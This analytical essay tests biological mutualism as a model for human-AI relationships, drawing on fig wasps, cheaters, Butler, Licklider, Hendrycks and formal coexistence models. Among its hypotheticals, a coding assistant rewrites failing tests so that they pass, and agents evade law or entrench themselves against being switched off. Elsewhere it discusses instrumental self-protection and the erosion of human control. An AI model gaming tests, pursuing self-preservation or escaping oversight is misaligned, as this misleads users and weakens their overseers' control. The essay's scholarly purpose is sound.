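# Where the comparison between biological mutualism and human-AI relationships breaks down

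## What mutualism means in biology and how the idea was applied to computers

Mutualism is an interaction between two species in which each does better than it would without the other. Insects carry pollen for plants and drink their nectar, and mammals feed the gut bacteria that help keep them alive. Since at least 1863, writers have used such relationships to describe how people and machines might live together, and the comparison has returned with modern artificial intelligence (AI). People increasingly rely on AI systems, which need chips, electricity and human labour. Some hope that if each side needs the other, the relationship will stay good for both. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, finds versions of this hope among economists, heads of AI companies and legal scholars, and draws on biology to argue against it.

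The ecologist Judith Bronstein, whom the recent papers on humans and AI cite, defined mutualisms in *Conditional outcomes in mutualistic interactions* (1994) as "interspecific interactions in which both partners experience a net benefit". The benefit has to be net because both partners give something up. The common milkweed, for example, puts up to 37% of the sugars it makes during flowering into nectar. Neither partner acts out of generosity. Most pollinators abandon a plant species once they find more or better nectar elsewhere, and Bronstein describes the arrangement as mutual exploitation for mutual gain.

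Biologists measure net benefit against a no-interaction baseline, which is how well a party would do if the other party did not exist. They have not always applied this baseline in the same way. Boucher, James and Keeler (1982) noted that two definitions of "benefit" had coexisted for decades. One compares the fitness (roughly, the reproductive success) of individuals that take part in the interaction with that of individuals that do not. This definition suits questions about evolution but works poorly for questions about whole populations.

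Ecologists often classify interactions by whether each side gains or loses. Boucher and colleagues write mutualism as +/+ and commensalism, in which one side gains and the other is unaffected, as +/0. Parasitism is +/−. Mongabay-India's *What is mutualism* (2023) gives human examples: many of the microbes on our skin are commensals, and tapeworms and lice are parasites. These examples are all cases of symbiosis, which originally meant any close, lasting association between species, whether helpful, harmful or neutral to either one. Many people use "symbiosis" to mean mutualism, which has caused trouble in writing about computers.

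Bronstein thought the grid of signs misleading because the same two species can fit different categories at different times. Her main example is a study by Cushman and Whitham of treehoppers in northern Arizona. Treehoppers are sap-sucking insects that excrete a sugary fluid, and ants harvest the fluid and attack the treehoppers' enemies. When the researchers kept ants off some plants in 1985 and 1987, the number of treehoppers per plant fell by 54 to 68%. In 1986 the same treatment had no detectable effect. The ants were about as common as before, but a jumping spider that eats treehoppers was rare that year, so the ants had little to protect them from. For that season the relationship was close to commensalism. Similarly, plants that get phosphorus from root fungi in exchange for sugars reduce or even eliminate the fungi when phosphorus is added to the soil. Bronstein therefore treats mutualism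 as an outcome on a range that runs through commensalism to outright harm, and where a pair of species falls on it depends on what each currently gains and loses.

### The fig and its wasp

The partnership between fig trees and the small wasps that pollinate them is among the most studied mutualisms. A fig is a closed flower head with its flowers on the inside. The only way in is a tunnel between overlapping scales, and usually only the pollinating wasps get through, according to *An early gall-inducing parasitic wasp adversely affects the fitness of its host*. A female wasp crawls in carrying pollen from the fig where she grew up, pollinates the flowers and lays eggs in some of them. Each flower that receives an egg swells into a gall that feeds a young wasp, while those that receive only pollen make seeds.

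The tree gives up part of its seed crop, and in exchange the wasp carries its pollen, usually as the only animal able to. The wasp gets food and shelter for her young. The young wasps are also of some value to the tree, since the females will carry its pollen to other trees. Such close dependence is risky. In the Costa Rican fig *Ficus pertusa*, Bronstein found that the share of flower heads that received pollen ranged from 1 to 100% and averaged only 65%, according to the BIO5 Institute's *Judith Bronstein* page.

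Biologists call a partner in a mutualism a cheater if it takes the benefit and gives less than others do, or nothing, in return. The word implies no intention. A fig wasp's opportunity to cheat depends on how it pollinates. *Does Transport Matter?* (2026) reports that wasps pollinate actively in about two thirds of fig species. *Extremely high proportions of male flowers and geographic variation in floral ratios*, a study of an Asian fig, describes the steps. After leaving her gall, the female finds the anthers and uses her forelegs to load pollen into pockets on her thorax. Inside the next fig, she takes the pollen out and places it on the flowers, generally while laying her eggs. A female that skipped the loading and unloading could still lay eggs, and the tree would feed her young without receiving any pollen.

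A female fig wasp could also lay eggs in more of the flowers and leave fewer to become seeds. Dunn, Segar and colleagues (2008) note in *A Role for Parasites in Stabilising the Fig-Pollinator Mutualism* that in many fig species the galls are in the inner ovules and the seeds in the outer ones, which suggests that wasps avoid the outer ovules or that something keeps them out.

In the remaining third of fig species, pollination is passive. Pollen dusts the wasps as they emerge and rubs off inside the next fig. *Phenological Adaptations in Ficus tikoua Exhibit Convergence with Unrelated Extra-Tropical Fig Trees* places the edible fig, *Ficus carica*, in this group. Its pollinator is the *Blastophaga* wasp that the computing pioneer J. C. R. Licklider made famous among engineers. His example happens to be a wasp that spends almost no effort on pollination, so it has almost none to withhold.

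Cheaters do appear elsewhere. *Multiple Coexisting Species and the First Known Case of a Cheater* reports on moths that pollinate an Asian tree and lay their eggs in its flowers. One species, *Epicephala impolliniferens*, belongs to a lineage of pollinating moths but has lost both the pollinating behavior and the fine hairs on its proboscis. Researchers have also observed cheaters among fig wasps and yucca moths.

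### Why cheaters do not take over

Suppose every wasp gets a benefit *b* from the fig, and the time and effort of pollinating reduce a wasp's gain by *c*. A pollinator ends up with *b* − *c* and a cheater with *b*. The cheater does better however large *b* is, so the descendants of cheaters should make up a growing share of each generation until no pollinators remain. Helping can persist only if helpers get an extra return *r*, greater than *c*, that cheaters miss.

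*Strategy Diversity Stabilizes Mutualism through Investment Cycles, Phase Polymorphism, and Spatial Bubbles* describes the same puzzle and adds that consistent cheating by one partner can turn a mutualism into parasitism. It also explains why kin selection, a familiar explanation for cooperation within a species, doesn't apply here. Animals often help relatives, and the genes behind the help spread because the relatives carry them too, but a fig and a wasp are not relatives. Mutualisms are widespread nonetheless. *Carbon allocation and competition maintain variation in plant root mutualisms* contrasts the theoretical prediction that mutualisms inevitably collapse with field evidence that helpers and cheaters can persist together over long spans of evolutionary time.

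Biologists have three main answers. Partner fidelity feedback occurs when two partners stay together and prosper or fail together, so each benefits from helping the other, as with a host and the microbes it passes to its offspring. Partner choice means selecting or keeping the partners that help most. For example, fish that visit cleaner fish to lose their parasites avoid cleaners that bite healthy flesh. A sanction is a loss that one side imposes on a partner for not cooperating, and biologists have run experiments to look for sanctions in fig trees. Each of these mechanisms gives helpers more than cheaters, and the difference is the *r* in the sum above.

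The boundaries between these mechanisms depend partly on how they are classified. *Acknowledging selection at sub-organismal levels resolves controversy on pro-cooperation mechanisms* describes a widely used scheme that classifies them all, including sanctions, as either partner choice or partner fidelity feedback. Keeping sanctions separate is still useful, because punishing a partner and leaving it require different powers.

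A more substantial disagreement is over whether choice and sanctions are needed at all. *A simple plant–mycorrhizal fungal resource trade co‐evolution model explains mutualism stability* (2025) simulates one plant trading with one fungus. In parts of the model, a change that harms the plant also harms the fungus, and the partnership stays stable without any measure against cheats. This depends on the one-to-one pairing, because a fungus that has a plant to itself benefits from whatever it adds to the plant's growth. If ten fungi share the plant, a cheater gets the same return as its helpful neighbours, and the earlier arithmetic applies again. Fig pollination may be stable without choice or sanctions for a different reason. In actively pollinated species, the wasp larvae often feed on tissue that forms only after fertilisation, which is probably richer food, so a wasp that pollinates may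 be feeding her own young better.

### Butler, Licklider and their successors

The comparison with machines began in 1863, four years after Darwin's *Origin of Species*, when Samuel Butler, an English writer then farming sheep in New Zealand, sent a letter under the name Cellarius to a Christchurch newspaper, The Press, which published it as *Darwin Among the Machines*. Butler proposed that machines had developed through their usefulness to humans, as plants and animals had through natural selection, and that they would in time replace us as the dominant kind. People would then be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. He thought this bearable because machines would depend on us for repair, fuel and the making of new machines, much as we depend on our animals, and so would treat us kindly.

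Butler also wrote that humans would always control the reproduction of machines, but a few lines later he said this would last only until machines developed reproductive organs of their own, which humans had every interest in giving them. The letter ends with a call to destroy every machine immediately. Lo and Zhao (2026) treat the sentence about kindness as a conjecture and test it with a model in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*.

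Nearly a century later, Licklider (1960) opened *Man-Computer Symbiosis* with the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it. The tree cannot reproduce without the insect, he wrote, the insect cannot eat without the tree, and together they form a thriving partnership. No such partnership yet existed between people and computers, and he wanted engineers to build one. He based part of his case on observing his own work in 1957, when he found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, which included finding data, converting units and plotting graphs. Computers could take over those chores while people set the goals, framed the hypotheses and judged the results.

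Licklider defined symbiosis with a dictionary phrase about dissimilar organisms living together in close association, which also covers parasites such as tapeworms. He meant mutualism, but he does not say in the paper what the computer gains. He also does not discuss cheating, which is reasonable for 1960, when a computer had no behaviour of its own to withhold. The prerequisites he lists are advances in time sharing, memory, programming languages and input and output equipment. He conceded that machines would probably come to dominate thinking in the distant future, and called the partnership an interim that might last 10 years or 500.

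Farmer and Belin (1991), in *Artificial Life*, expected organisms of human design, able to reproduce and evolve, to appear within fifty to a hundred years. They thought people would at first rewrite the "genomes" of these organisms for commercial ends, and both sides would gain. They called this symbiotic Lamarckian evolution, after Lamarck's idea that parents hand on traits acquired during life, because a designed improvement can pass directly to the next generation without waiting for a lucky mutation. Cars already evolve in this loose sense whenever engineers revise the blueprints. Farmer and Belin thought control over the genome could later pass to the machines themselves. Butler had seen the same weakness in 1863, since in both accounts the partnership depends on humans controlling how machines reproduce.

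The most recent revival uses a different biological model, the complex cell, which arose when two independent microbes merged. In September 2025 the evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg asked in *PNAS* whether humans and AI could become a single evolutionary individual, meaning a unit that varies, reproduces and passes on traits as a whole, so that natural selection acts on it. The complex cell is their precedent, according to the Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025). The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) describes a possible future in which humans supply reproduction and energy while AI serves as the informational hub. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, had already argued that such a merger was within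 reach if people's AI devices passed to their children. Both biologists present the idea as speculative and warn that AI evolving on its own by Darwinian rules could become uncontrollable.

Over 160 years, writers have compared machines to farmers, fig wasps, engineered organisms and half of a cell. Each comparison implies a different forecast. Livestock live under their keepers' control, figs and wasps remain separate species that need each other, and the microbes inside complex cells lost the ability to live independently. The present relationship between people and AI resembles each of these in some respect, so we can't use resemblance to decide which forecast to believe.

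### When a biological lesson carries over

Paul Bartha's article in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning*, distinguishes the heuristic role of analogies, suggesting ideas worth pursuing, from their justificatory role, giving reasons to believe a conclusion. Licklider's fig analogy served the heuristic role well, because engineers could aim for close coupling between people and computers whether or not the computer gained anything. Butler used his livestock analogy to justify a conclusion. He inferred from how people treat animals that it was "reasonable to suppose" that machines would treat people kindly, and that inference needs support.

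The mid-century philosopher Mary Hesse gave the classic account of what makes an analogy fruitful. As the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science summarises it, the two domains have similar parts that correspond, and causal relations tie the parts together within each domain. Her stock example pairs sound with light. Echoes correspond to reflections, loudness to brightness and pitch to colour. Sound needs a medium such as air because, unlike light, it consists of moving matter. Nineteenth-century physicists supposed that light, being a wave too, must travel through a medium of its own, the ether, which does not exist.

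Bartha's account turns this into two requirements. The source domain must contain a clear connection between the features the two cases share and the feature being projected. There must also be reason to think the same kind of connection could hold in the target, with no critical difference preventing it. Not everyone believes such rules can be made complete. In *The Material Theory of Induction*, the philosopher John Norton agrees that bare analogy "authorizes too many inferences", but argues that the more elaborate schemes of Hesse and Bartha do not escape this problem. He holds that a fact about the particular subject is what licenses an inference. For mutualism, the two positions recommend much the same thing, which is to find out what produces the result among organisms and then look for it among people and AI systems.

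A lesson from biology carries over when the causal mechanism behind it is also present in the human-AI case. Resemblance alone is not enough. This rule would be too narrow for analogies in general, because some good scientific analogies rest on relations that are not causal. It fits here because the lessons people want from mutualism are about what causes partners to keep helping or to stop.

Butler's argument starts from a shared feature, dependence, and projects another, kind treatment. But dependence does not produce good treatment even within biology. A tapeworm depends on its host about as completely as a fig wasp depends on its fig. They differ in whether helping brings the helper a return that cheaters miss. Lo and Zhao make the corresponding point about AI. If some AI systems make people richer or more numerous, and people then support AI systems in general, the systems that contributed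 nothing share the gain. Dependence on humans favours helpful AI only where people preferentially support the systems that helped.

Under this test, it also does not matter by itself that AI systems are software and have no DNA, because selection needs only copying, inherited variation and unequal success at being copied. A difference matters when it interrupts the mechanism. This could happen to partner choice and sanctions because, as Mohseni points out, both require leverage, the ability to withhold something the partner needs. A fish can swim away from a bad cleaner, and the cleaner goes hungry. Whether people can do the equivalent to an AI system, and whether the loss would affect which systems get copied next, are questions of fact that the fish example does not settle.

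## What counts as a benefit to an AI system

A biologist can tell whether a fig wasp benefits from its fig by counting the daughters that survive to lay eggs. Biologists usually measure benefit by surviving offspring because these determine which traits become common. Counting them is simple for wasps because it is clear what counts as one wasp and which wasp is whose daughter.

It is unclear what to count as an individual AI system. The language models behind chatbots and coding assistants are files of numbers, called weights. A company can load one file onto thousands of processors in the morning and switch half of them off at night, when fewer people are using it. Calling that a mass death would be odd, because the company can load the file again the next day. Ancestry is also unclear, because engineers may start a new version from the old weights or train it from scratch and reuse only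 their methods. An AI lineage is a series of AI systems in which later versions inherit weights, training methods or policies from earlier ones. This definition covers both cases only because someone chose to make it broad. Biologists face a milder form of the problem with aspens, because hundreds of trunks can grow from one root system and count as either one tree or hundreds.

The no-interaction baseline gives an answer, but not a useful one. Without people there would be no AI systems, so by number of copies every system now in use does better than the baseline, just as a tapeworm does better with a host than without one. Saying more requires choosing a measure of benefit and something to compare it with. The measure could be the copies or computing power that a lineage has, progress toward the system's own goals, or the system's welfare. Another option is to say that nothing counts as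 a benefit to an AI system.

### Copies and computing power

Lo and Zhao stay closest to biology. They define an individual as an "instance", a fixed amount of computing power that is enough to run one copy of a reference model, and the rest of their translation follows from this definition. A model that needs eight times as much computing power counts as eight instances, so population size measures computing power, not the number of models in use.

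| In biology | In Lo and Zhao's model of AI |
|---|---|
| Organism | One instance; instances that share a policy form a lineage |
| Lifespan | One cycle of training and deployment, from a few months to a year |
| Number of descendants | Instances carried into the next cycle |
| Heritable behaviour | The policy, which designers can pass on more or less faithfully |
| Risk from a shared environment | A failure that hits shared weights, data, hardware or infrastructure |
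| Habitat | Markets, energy and hardware supply, law and the human population |
| One generation per human generation | 25 to 120 AI generations per human generation |

An instance earns resources such as revenue and attention, which are used to create further instances. Suppose one instance earns enough to fund three in the next cycle. If it instead spends a fifth of its earnings on a service to people, such as public health work, the rest funds 2.4. Lo and Zhao call the first kind of behaviour self-directed and the second aligned, and they ask when selection could favour aligned behaviour even though it leaves less to fund further instances.

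This measure does not require an AI system to want anything or to have experiences, and an outsider could in principle check it against data on computing power. Oddly, though, paid work does not count as the aligned service, because it is the source of an instance's earnings. Lo and Zhao also assume that self-directed activity harms people. Under a literal reading of their equations, a useful product counts as a harm if its maker puts all the revenue into expansion.

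Lo and Zhao measure how AI affects humans by population growth. In their equation, AI changes the human population's growth rate by an amount proportional to *f*β₊ − (1 − *f*)β₋, where *f* is the share of AI instances that behave in the aligned way, β₊ is the good an aligned instance does and β₋ is the harm a self-directed one does. People do better than they would without AI only if *f* is greater than β₋ ÷ (β₊ + β₋), which is one half when the good and the harm are equal. By this measure, a tool that makes people richer without changing their number does not benefit them. Lo and Zhao present the equation as a simplification that leaves out how AI produces these effects.

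### Progress toward the system's own goals

Mohseni defines benefit by payoff and uses fitness only to study which AI variants spread. In his model the AI has a goal, and its "goal output" is how much of that goal it achieves with the resources it gets. Humans receive a share *x* of all resources and the AI receives the rest. The AI is fully productive only if the human share is large enough to sustain the labour, institutions and infrastructure the AI relies on. Below that level, its output falls to a fraction θ of what it would otherwise be, where θ measures how independent the AI is of people.

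Suppose an AI could produce 10 units of output with all the resources and full human support, and people need a fifth of the resources to provide that support. If people get a quarter, they can provide full support, and the AI produces 7.5 units with the rest. If θ is 0.3, the same AI would produce 3 units with all the resources and no human contribution. This is its no-interaction baseline, so it gains 4.5 units from the partnership. Mohseni's baseline is what the AI could produce without people, setting aside the fact that people built it. This makes the comparison informative, because a sufficiently independent AI could do worse with people than without them.

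Mohseni defines an AI system's goals by what it reliably does, much as economists infer a shopper's preferences from purchases. He makes no claim about the system's inner states. His argument requires only that AI systems act as if they pursue goals, and that these goals can differ from the ones their developers intended. He cites several experiments in which researchers observed this.

Behaviour often fits more than one goal. An assistant that writes code until the tests pass may be acting as if its goal were passing tests, pleasing the user or producing working software. These goals lead to the same behaviour until the assistant gets a chance to edit the tests. Until then, an observer can't tell which output to measure.

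The measure also becomes circular when the AI cares about people. Mohseni makes the AI's payoff a weighted average of its own goal output and the human payoff, with its degree of alignment as the weight on the human payoff. At full alignment the two payoffs are identical, so the AI benefits whenever people get anything at all. The relationship then counts as mutualism whenever people are better off than before AI, and the AI's plus sign adds no information.

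### Humans and AI as coupled populations

Chakraborty (2026), in *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, combines several kinds of gain in one system of equations. Every human and AI agent has scores for physical viability, psychological trust and social legitimacy. Each AI agent also has a score for "developmental freedom", meaning bounded growth of its own. Humans and AI agents each supply some things and need others, such as energy, data, maintenance or information. For each human-AI pair, Chakraborty averages how well each one's supplies match the other's needs. The better the match and the more contact the pair has, the more strongly they raise each other's scores.

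The equations then add up a total for the whole society:

*J* = α*S* + β*U* + γ*R* + δ*D* − λ*C*

Here *S* is safety, *U* is mutual utility, *R* is reversibility (how easily people can undo what happens), *D* is the AI's developmental freedom and *C* is conflict. The Greek letters are weights. At every moment, all the scores change in the direction that raises *J* fastest.

Chakraborty therefore assumes much of the answer about what AI gains. In the model, meeting an AI's needs adds to the same total, *J*, as meeting a human's, and so does AI growth, until a limiting term outweighs it. Chakraborty proves that *J* never falls, but this follows directly from the rule that everything in the model moves uphill on *J*. The rule also excludes cheating, because no agent pursues its own interest against the total. Chakraborty acknowledges that the model does not yet capture complex strategic behaviour,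 hidden information or deliberate misrepresentation.

Chakraborty's simulations track four quantities, which are human viability, AI development, governance and conflict. A "coexistence index" is high when the first three are high together and conflict is under control. The index reached 0.991 with moderate governance. Without governance it fell to 0.320, and AI gained a large advantage over people. With excessive governance it was 0.352, though AI did not dominate. Chakraborty also ran the model from a 35-by-35 grid of initial levels of AI development and governance. Of these runs, 52.5% ended in coexistence, 40.5% in AI domination and 7.0% in a state of low benefit for both sides. Runs that began with high AI development tended to end in domination.

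The 52.5% figure is the share of a grid whose limits Chakraborty chose, not the probability that things go well. A grid with more high starting values for AI development would give a lower figure. The parameters are also not estimated from data. Chakraborty built the rule that governance restrains conflict into the model, so the rise in conflict without governance can't confirm that rule. Excessive governance scores poorly partly because the index counts AI development as part of success. Someone who regards AI as a tool would leave that component out and might rank the three cases differently.

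Simulations like these can show whether a set of assumptions is consistent and what follows from it. To count as evidence about real systems, the model would need measurable variables and predictions that could fail. Chakraborty describes the runs as consistency and stress tests of a stylised model, not measurements of human-AI systems.

### Welfare

Welfare is how well things go for an individual from its own point of view. A thermostat reaches its target temperature many times a day, but few people think things are going well for it. An AI system can gain welfare from working with people only if things can go well or badly for it. Chakraborty leaves the moral status of AI open, and a system could have Mohseni's "as if" goals without having any welfare.

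Philosophers disagree about what the capacity for welfare requires. Some tie it to experiences such as pleasure and pain, others to having desires that the world can satisfy or frustrate. The second view would bring welfare closer to Mohseni's measure, though a system that acts as if it had goals may not have desires in the sense this view requires. Researchers have no agreed test for whether an AI system has such experiences or desires.

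Biologists can ignore welfare when they study figs, because a fig tree can leave more seeds whether or not it feels anything. But animals that clearly have welfare can reproduce successfully and still fare badly. Farmed chickens outnumber every species of wild bird, and many of them live in miserable conditions. An AI lineage could likewise run on enormous computing power while its instances fared badly or had no welfare at all.

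It is also unclear what baseline to measure a benefit against. An AI system that would not exist without people has no level of welfare in their absence, and philosophers dispute whether existing can be better for someone than never having existed.

### The AI as a tool

If an AI system has no goals or welfare of its own, it may be best to say that it gains nothing, just as a hammer gains nothing from carpentry. Mohseni allows for this case and says the second party is then the people who control the AI. But he requires a tool with no goals of its own to be perfectly aligned with at least some group of humans, which is a demanding condition.

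In an article that ScienceAlert republished, Rachael Brown, a philosopher at the Australian National University, and the evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks argue that smartphones have become parasites. In their account, the relationship began as a mutualism because phones helped people keep in touch, find their way and look things up. Popular apps then came to serve their makers and advertisers more than their users, who lose sleep and suffer weaker offline relationships and mood disorders.

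A head louse gets blood, but Brown and Brooks name no comparable gain for the phone, and the benefit goes to companies and advertisers. The relationship turns from mutualism into parasitism because its effect on the user changes, while the phone gains nothing at either stage. Downes (2025), summarising the journal paper behind the article, reports a softer label, "symbiotic partners" whose activity partly reflects the goals of the companies behind them. That label fits better because it leaves open whether the user gains.

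In ANU Reporter's *Is your smartphone helping you think or thinking for you*, Brown suggests that users ask who is benefiting and whether someone else is benefiting more. Unequal benefit does not make a phone a parasite, because partners in a mutualism can also gain very unequally. A user who gains a little from an app that earns its maker a fortune is still gaining. Parasitism requires that the user be worse off than without the phone. Brown and Brooks do not claim this for everyone at all times. Brown stresses how much phones have done for people with disabilities and with diabetes, and in ANU's *Smartphones* (2025) she calls users and phones akin to hosts and parasites "at least some of the time".

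It is also easy to pick the wrong comparison. As banks and governments move services into apps, a person who gives up their phone loses access to things that everyone once got at a counter. They may be worse off than a phone user, and worse off than if smartphones had never existed. Only the comparison with a world without smartphones uses the no-interaction baseline, and on that comparison even a phone that its owner can't do without might count as a parasite.

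### One coding assistant, several verdicts

Suppose a programmer pays a monthly fee for an AI coding assistant and finishes work sooner. The company spends part of the fee on running more of the model. The programmer gains more than the fee costs, so the human benefits. How to classify the relationship then depends on how it affects the AI system.

| Measure of AI benefit | What the assistant gains | Verdict |
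|---|---|---|
| Copies or computing power | More computing power, which the fees pay for | Mutualism |
| Its own goals | More passing tests, if its behaviour fits that goal | Mutualism |
| Welfare | Nothing, if it cannot fare well or badly | Commensalism |
| None, because it is a tool | Nothing; the company gains the fee | Trade between people |

If the assistant has welfare and the work reduces it, the welfare row changes to parasitism, with the programmer as the parasite. The last row is not mutualism in the biological sense, because the programmer and the company's owners belong to the same species.

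If engineers halved the computing power each copy needs, and lower prices then raised the number of copies in use by half, a count of copies would show 50% growth. In Lo and Zhao's terms, the population would have shrunk by a quarter, because all the copies together would use three quarters as much computing power as before.

Now suppose the assistant starts rewriting tests that its code fails. More tests pass, so by the goal measure it benefits more than before, but the programmer gets broken software, and the relationship changes from mutualism to parasitism. Measured in computing power, the assistant's benefit stays the same until the programmer notices and cancels the subscription.

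## Traits chosen by designers instead of shaped by natural selection

A fig wasp pollinates because her ancestors did and left enough daughters to pass the behavior on, while a coding assistant fixes bugs because a company trained it to and kept the version that did it best. The word "selection" fits both cases because some variants spread and others disappeared. Researchers disagree about how much this similarity implies. If natural selection also shapes AI systems, cheaters should spread among them too, unless helpful systems get some extra return. If people do the selecting, however, helpful systems may last simply because people want them.

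### Three conditions for natural selection

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich explain in *The Selfish Machine?* that the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions in 1970. Individuals in a population must differ from one another (variation), some kinds must survive and reproduce more than others (differences in fitness), and parents that leave more descendants must tend to have offspring that also leave more (heredity).

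Natural selection requires variation, inheritance, and differences in reproduction. Suppose half the wasps in a population cheat, and each cheater leaves three daughters while each pollinator leaves two. If daughters behave as their mothers did, cheaters make up three fifths of the next generation. If each daughter is equally likely to cheat or pollinate, whatever her mother did, the share stays at half, and cheating can't spread no matter how many more daughters cheaters leave.

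In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks (2023) applies the three conditions for natural selection to AI agents, which are systems that act with some independence. The agents differ in their goals and planning ability. New agents resemble older ones because developers customise existing systems, reuse data and designs, or imitate a rival's product. Hendrycks stresses that heredity requires only some similarity between versions. People adopt accurate or efficient agents more than others, so those designs spread. He finds the same pattern in web browsers, where users left Internet Explorer as it became slow and unreliable, Chrome spread, and Microsoft later built a browser on the technology behind Chrome.

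Hendrycks is right that AI development meets the conditions for natural selection, but these are easy to meet, and web browsers and poodle breeding meet them too. The conditions imply that some variants will become more common, but not which ones. A forecast that AI will be selfish or helpful needs further premises about what makes a system spread.

### Degrees of Darwinian evolution

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith proposed in 2009 that populations can meet Lewontin's conditions to different degrees. Boudry and Friederich use his idea of a "Darwinian space", whose dimensions are the ways evolution can be more or less like the textbook case. These include how accurately offspring copy their parents, whether small changes in a trait make small differences to success, and how much success depends on an individual's own features instead of luck. Most computer viruses are marginal cases because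 they spread at different rates but have no source of mutations, so selection has no new variants to act on.

AI development differs from textbook natural selection first of all in its source of variation. Cells copy DNA with at most about one lasting error per ten billion base pairs, and over many generations those errors supply new traits. Copying a file of model weights normally produces an identical file, so it adds almost no variation. New traits come mostly from engineers' deliberate changes, such as choosing different training data. According to a release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research in Hungary, evolving AI could inherit acquired traits, as Farmer and Belin expected of artificial organisms in 1991. But engineers have limited foresight, and they also try many variants and keep whichever works.

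Engineers can also make much larger changes. A lineage usually changes in small steps, and the organisms at every step have to survive. Engineers can discard a design and start from scratch because they have some idea of how the new one will behave.

Features also pass between AI lineages that have no common ancestor. Companies borrow ideas from competitors, and anyone can build on an openly published model. Boudry and Friederich think natural selection "loses traction" when family trees become this tangled. That seems too strong. As Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) describes, bacteria copy resistance genes from quite different lineages, and antibiotics still select for resistance. Tangled ancestry makes it harder to tell which lineage is most successful, but a single feature, such as a new way of helping or cheating people, can still spread beyond the descendants of the system that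 first had it.

An AI system's success also depends less on its own qualities than an organism's does. Hendrycks notes that Microsoft kept Internet Explorer in use partly by stopping users from removing it. An AI assistant can likewise spread because its maker built it into software people already had.

Boudry and Friederich think the most important dimension is whether an intelligent agent directs the process. The agent can direct the variation, the selection or both. They think directing selection matters more, and the history of breeding supports this view. Farmers couldn't control which mutations arose in their animals, but they changed the animals enormously by choosing which ones bred.

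### The case for selfish AI

Hendrycks argues that competition will push companies and armed forces to adopt the most effective agents they can get and hand over more decisions to them, because those that hold back will lose to rivals. If one firm tells its agent never to break the law and another tells its agent not to get caught breaking it, the second agent has more options and will sometimes do better. Similarly, an agent so tied into daily operations that removing it would be disruptive is more likely to be running next year than one that is easy to switch off. On this view, developers who build considerate agents don't solve the problem, because others will build less considerate ones that outcompete them.

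Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that spreads a system's own information, often at others' expense, whether or not the system intends anything. A pollinating fig wasp is selfish in this sense too, because she spreads her genes by carrying the fig's pollen. Biologists expect mutualists to be selfish in this way, so selection for selfishness rules out mutualism only if helping humans doesn't also help an AI system spread its information.

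Hendrycks argues that cooperating with humans will not benefit AI systems enough to last. Reciprocity continues only while each side can do something for the other. People cooperate with each other but rarely with ravens, and an AI far more capable than any human would have as little reason to cooperate with us. Kinship won't help, because we are more closely related to cows than to AI systems. He acknowledges that very unequal partnerships exist. The algae inside reef-building corals pass on up to 90% of the organic material they make, but the corals give them shelter and the compounds they need for photosynthesis. Developers could design AI systems that work properly only when people are doing well, but Hendrycks calls this an artificial imposition that evolutionary pressure might eventually get around.

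This second argument applies only to systems more capable than people at nearly everything, so it gives no reason for cooperation to fail before such systems exist. The examples about competition depend on the assumption that whoever chooses between the two agents rewards results and overlooks how the agent got them. A firm that pays the fines, or fears for its reputation, may prefer the agent that obeys the law. Competition can favour either agent, depending on what buyers, courts and regulators reward.

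### Domestication

Boudry and Friederich object that Hendrycks changes the meaning of natural selection partway through his argument. He starts from Lewontin's three conditions, which cover any process of unequal copying, including deliberate breeding. He ends with a conclusion about selfishness that is well supported only for blind selection, in which nobody chooses. Dogs meet all three conditions, but many breeds became meek and obedient because people killed aggressive animals or kept them from breeding.

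Domestication is evolution in which humans control the reproduction of another population and choose the traits that spread. According to *The concepts of “domestication” and “artificial selection”*, a history of Darwin's terms, control of reproduction became the defining criterion in the second half of the nineteenth century. House cats meet it only in part, because most choose their own mates. Boudry and Friederich think AI systems meet it fully. People decide which systems to build, release and drop, and GPT-5 did not evolve from GPT-4 through competition in the wild. Even researchers who evolve neural networks usually keep this control. As *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics* explains, a separate algorithm copies the successful networks and mutates the copies by rules the developers wrote.

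If Boudry and Friederich are right, cheating AI systems spread only if people copy them, and people will try not to. This is an important difference from figs and wasps, but, as they say, "domesticated" does not mean "safe". People have bred dogs to fight, and a military could breed AI systems to kill. Their argument makes the breeders' goals matter more than what AI systems would evolve to want, and those breeders are often companies that need revenue.

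Boudry and Friederich's conclusion also does not cover every reason to worry about AI. Some AI researchers expect a capable system to protect itself and acquire resources, whatever its evolutionary history, because doing so helps with almost any goal. Boudry and Friederich set aside this argument, known as instrumental convergence, in their paper. Boudry has since called it weak and speculative, but evidence about dogs neither supports nor undermines it.

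### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper in *PNAS* about "evolvable AI", meaning AI whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve. In their abstract, they distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes.

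In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry describes Tierra, an example of an ecosystem from the paper he is replying to. In this computer world, small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Over many generations, parasites appeared, followed by parasites of the parasites, though nobody had designed either. Tierra runs in isolation from other computers, so it shows what blind selection does to programs but not that AI systems are now subject to it.

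The two camps thus draw almost the same line. They disagree over whether human control will last.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that animal breeding is a poor guide because farmers selected for traits unrelated to control, such as fur colour or the taste of milk. Developers select AI for cognitive capacity, and humans control animals because humans have more of it. This is partly wrong about breeding, since breeders selected dogs for obedience, which bears directly on control. But dog breeders could count on remaining more intelligent than their dogs, and none tried to make dogs better than people at planning, persuasion or writing software, as developers are trying to do with AI.

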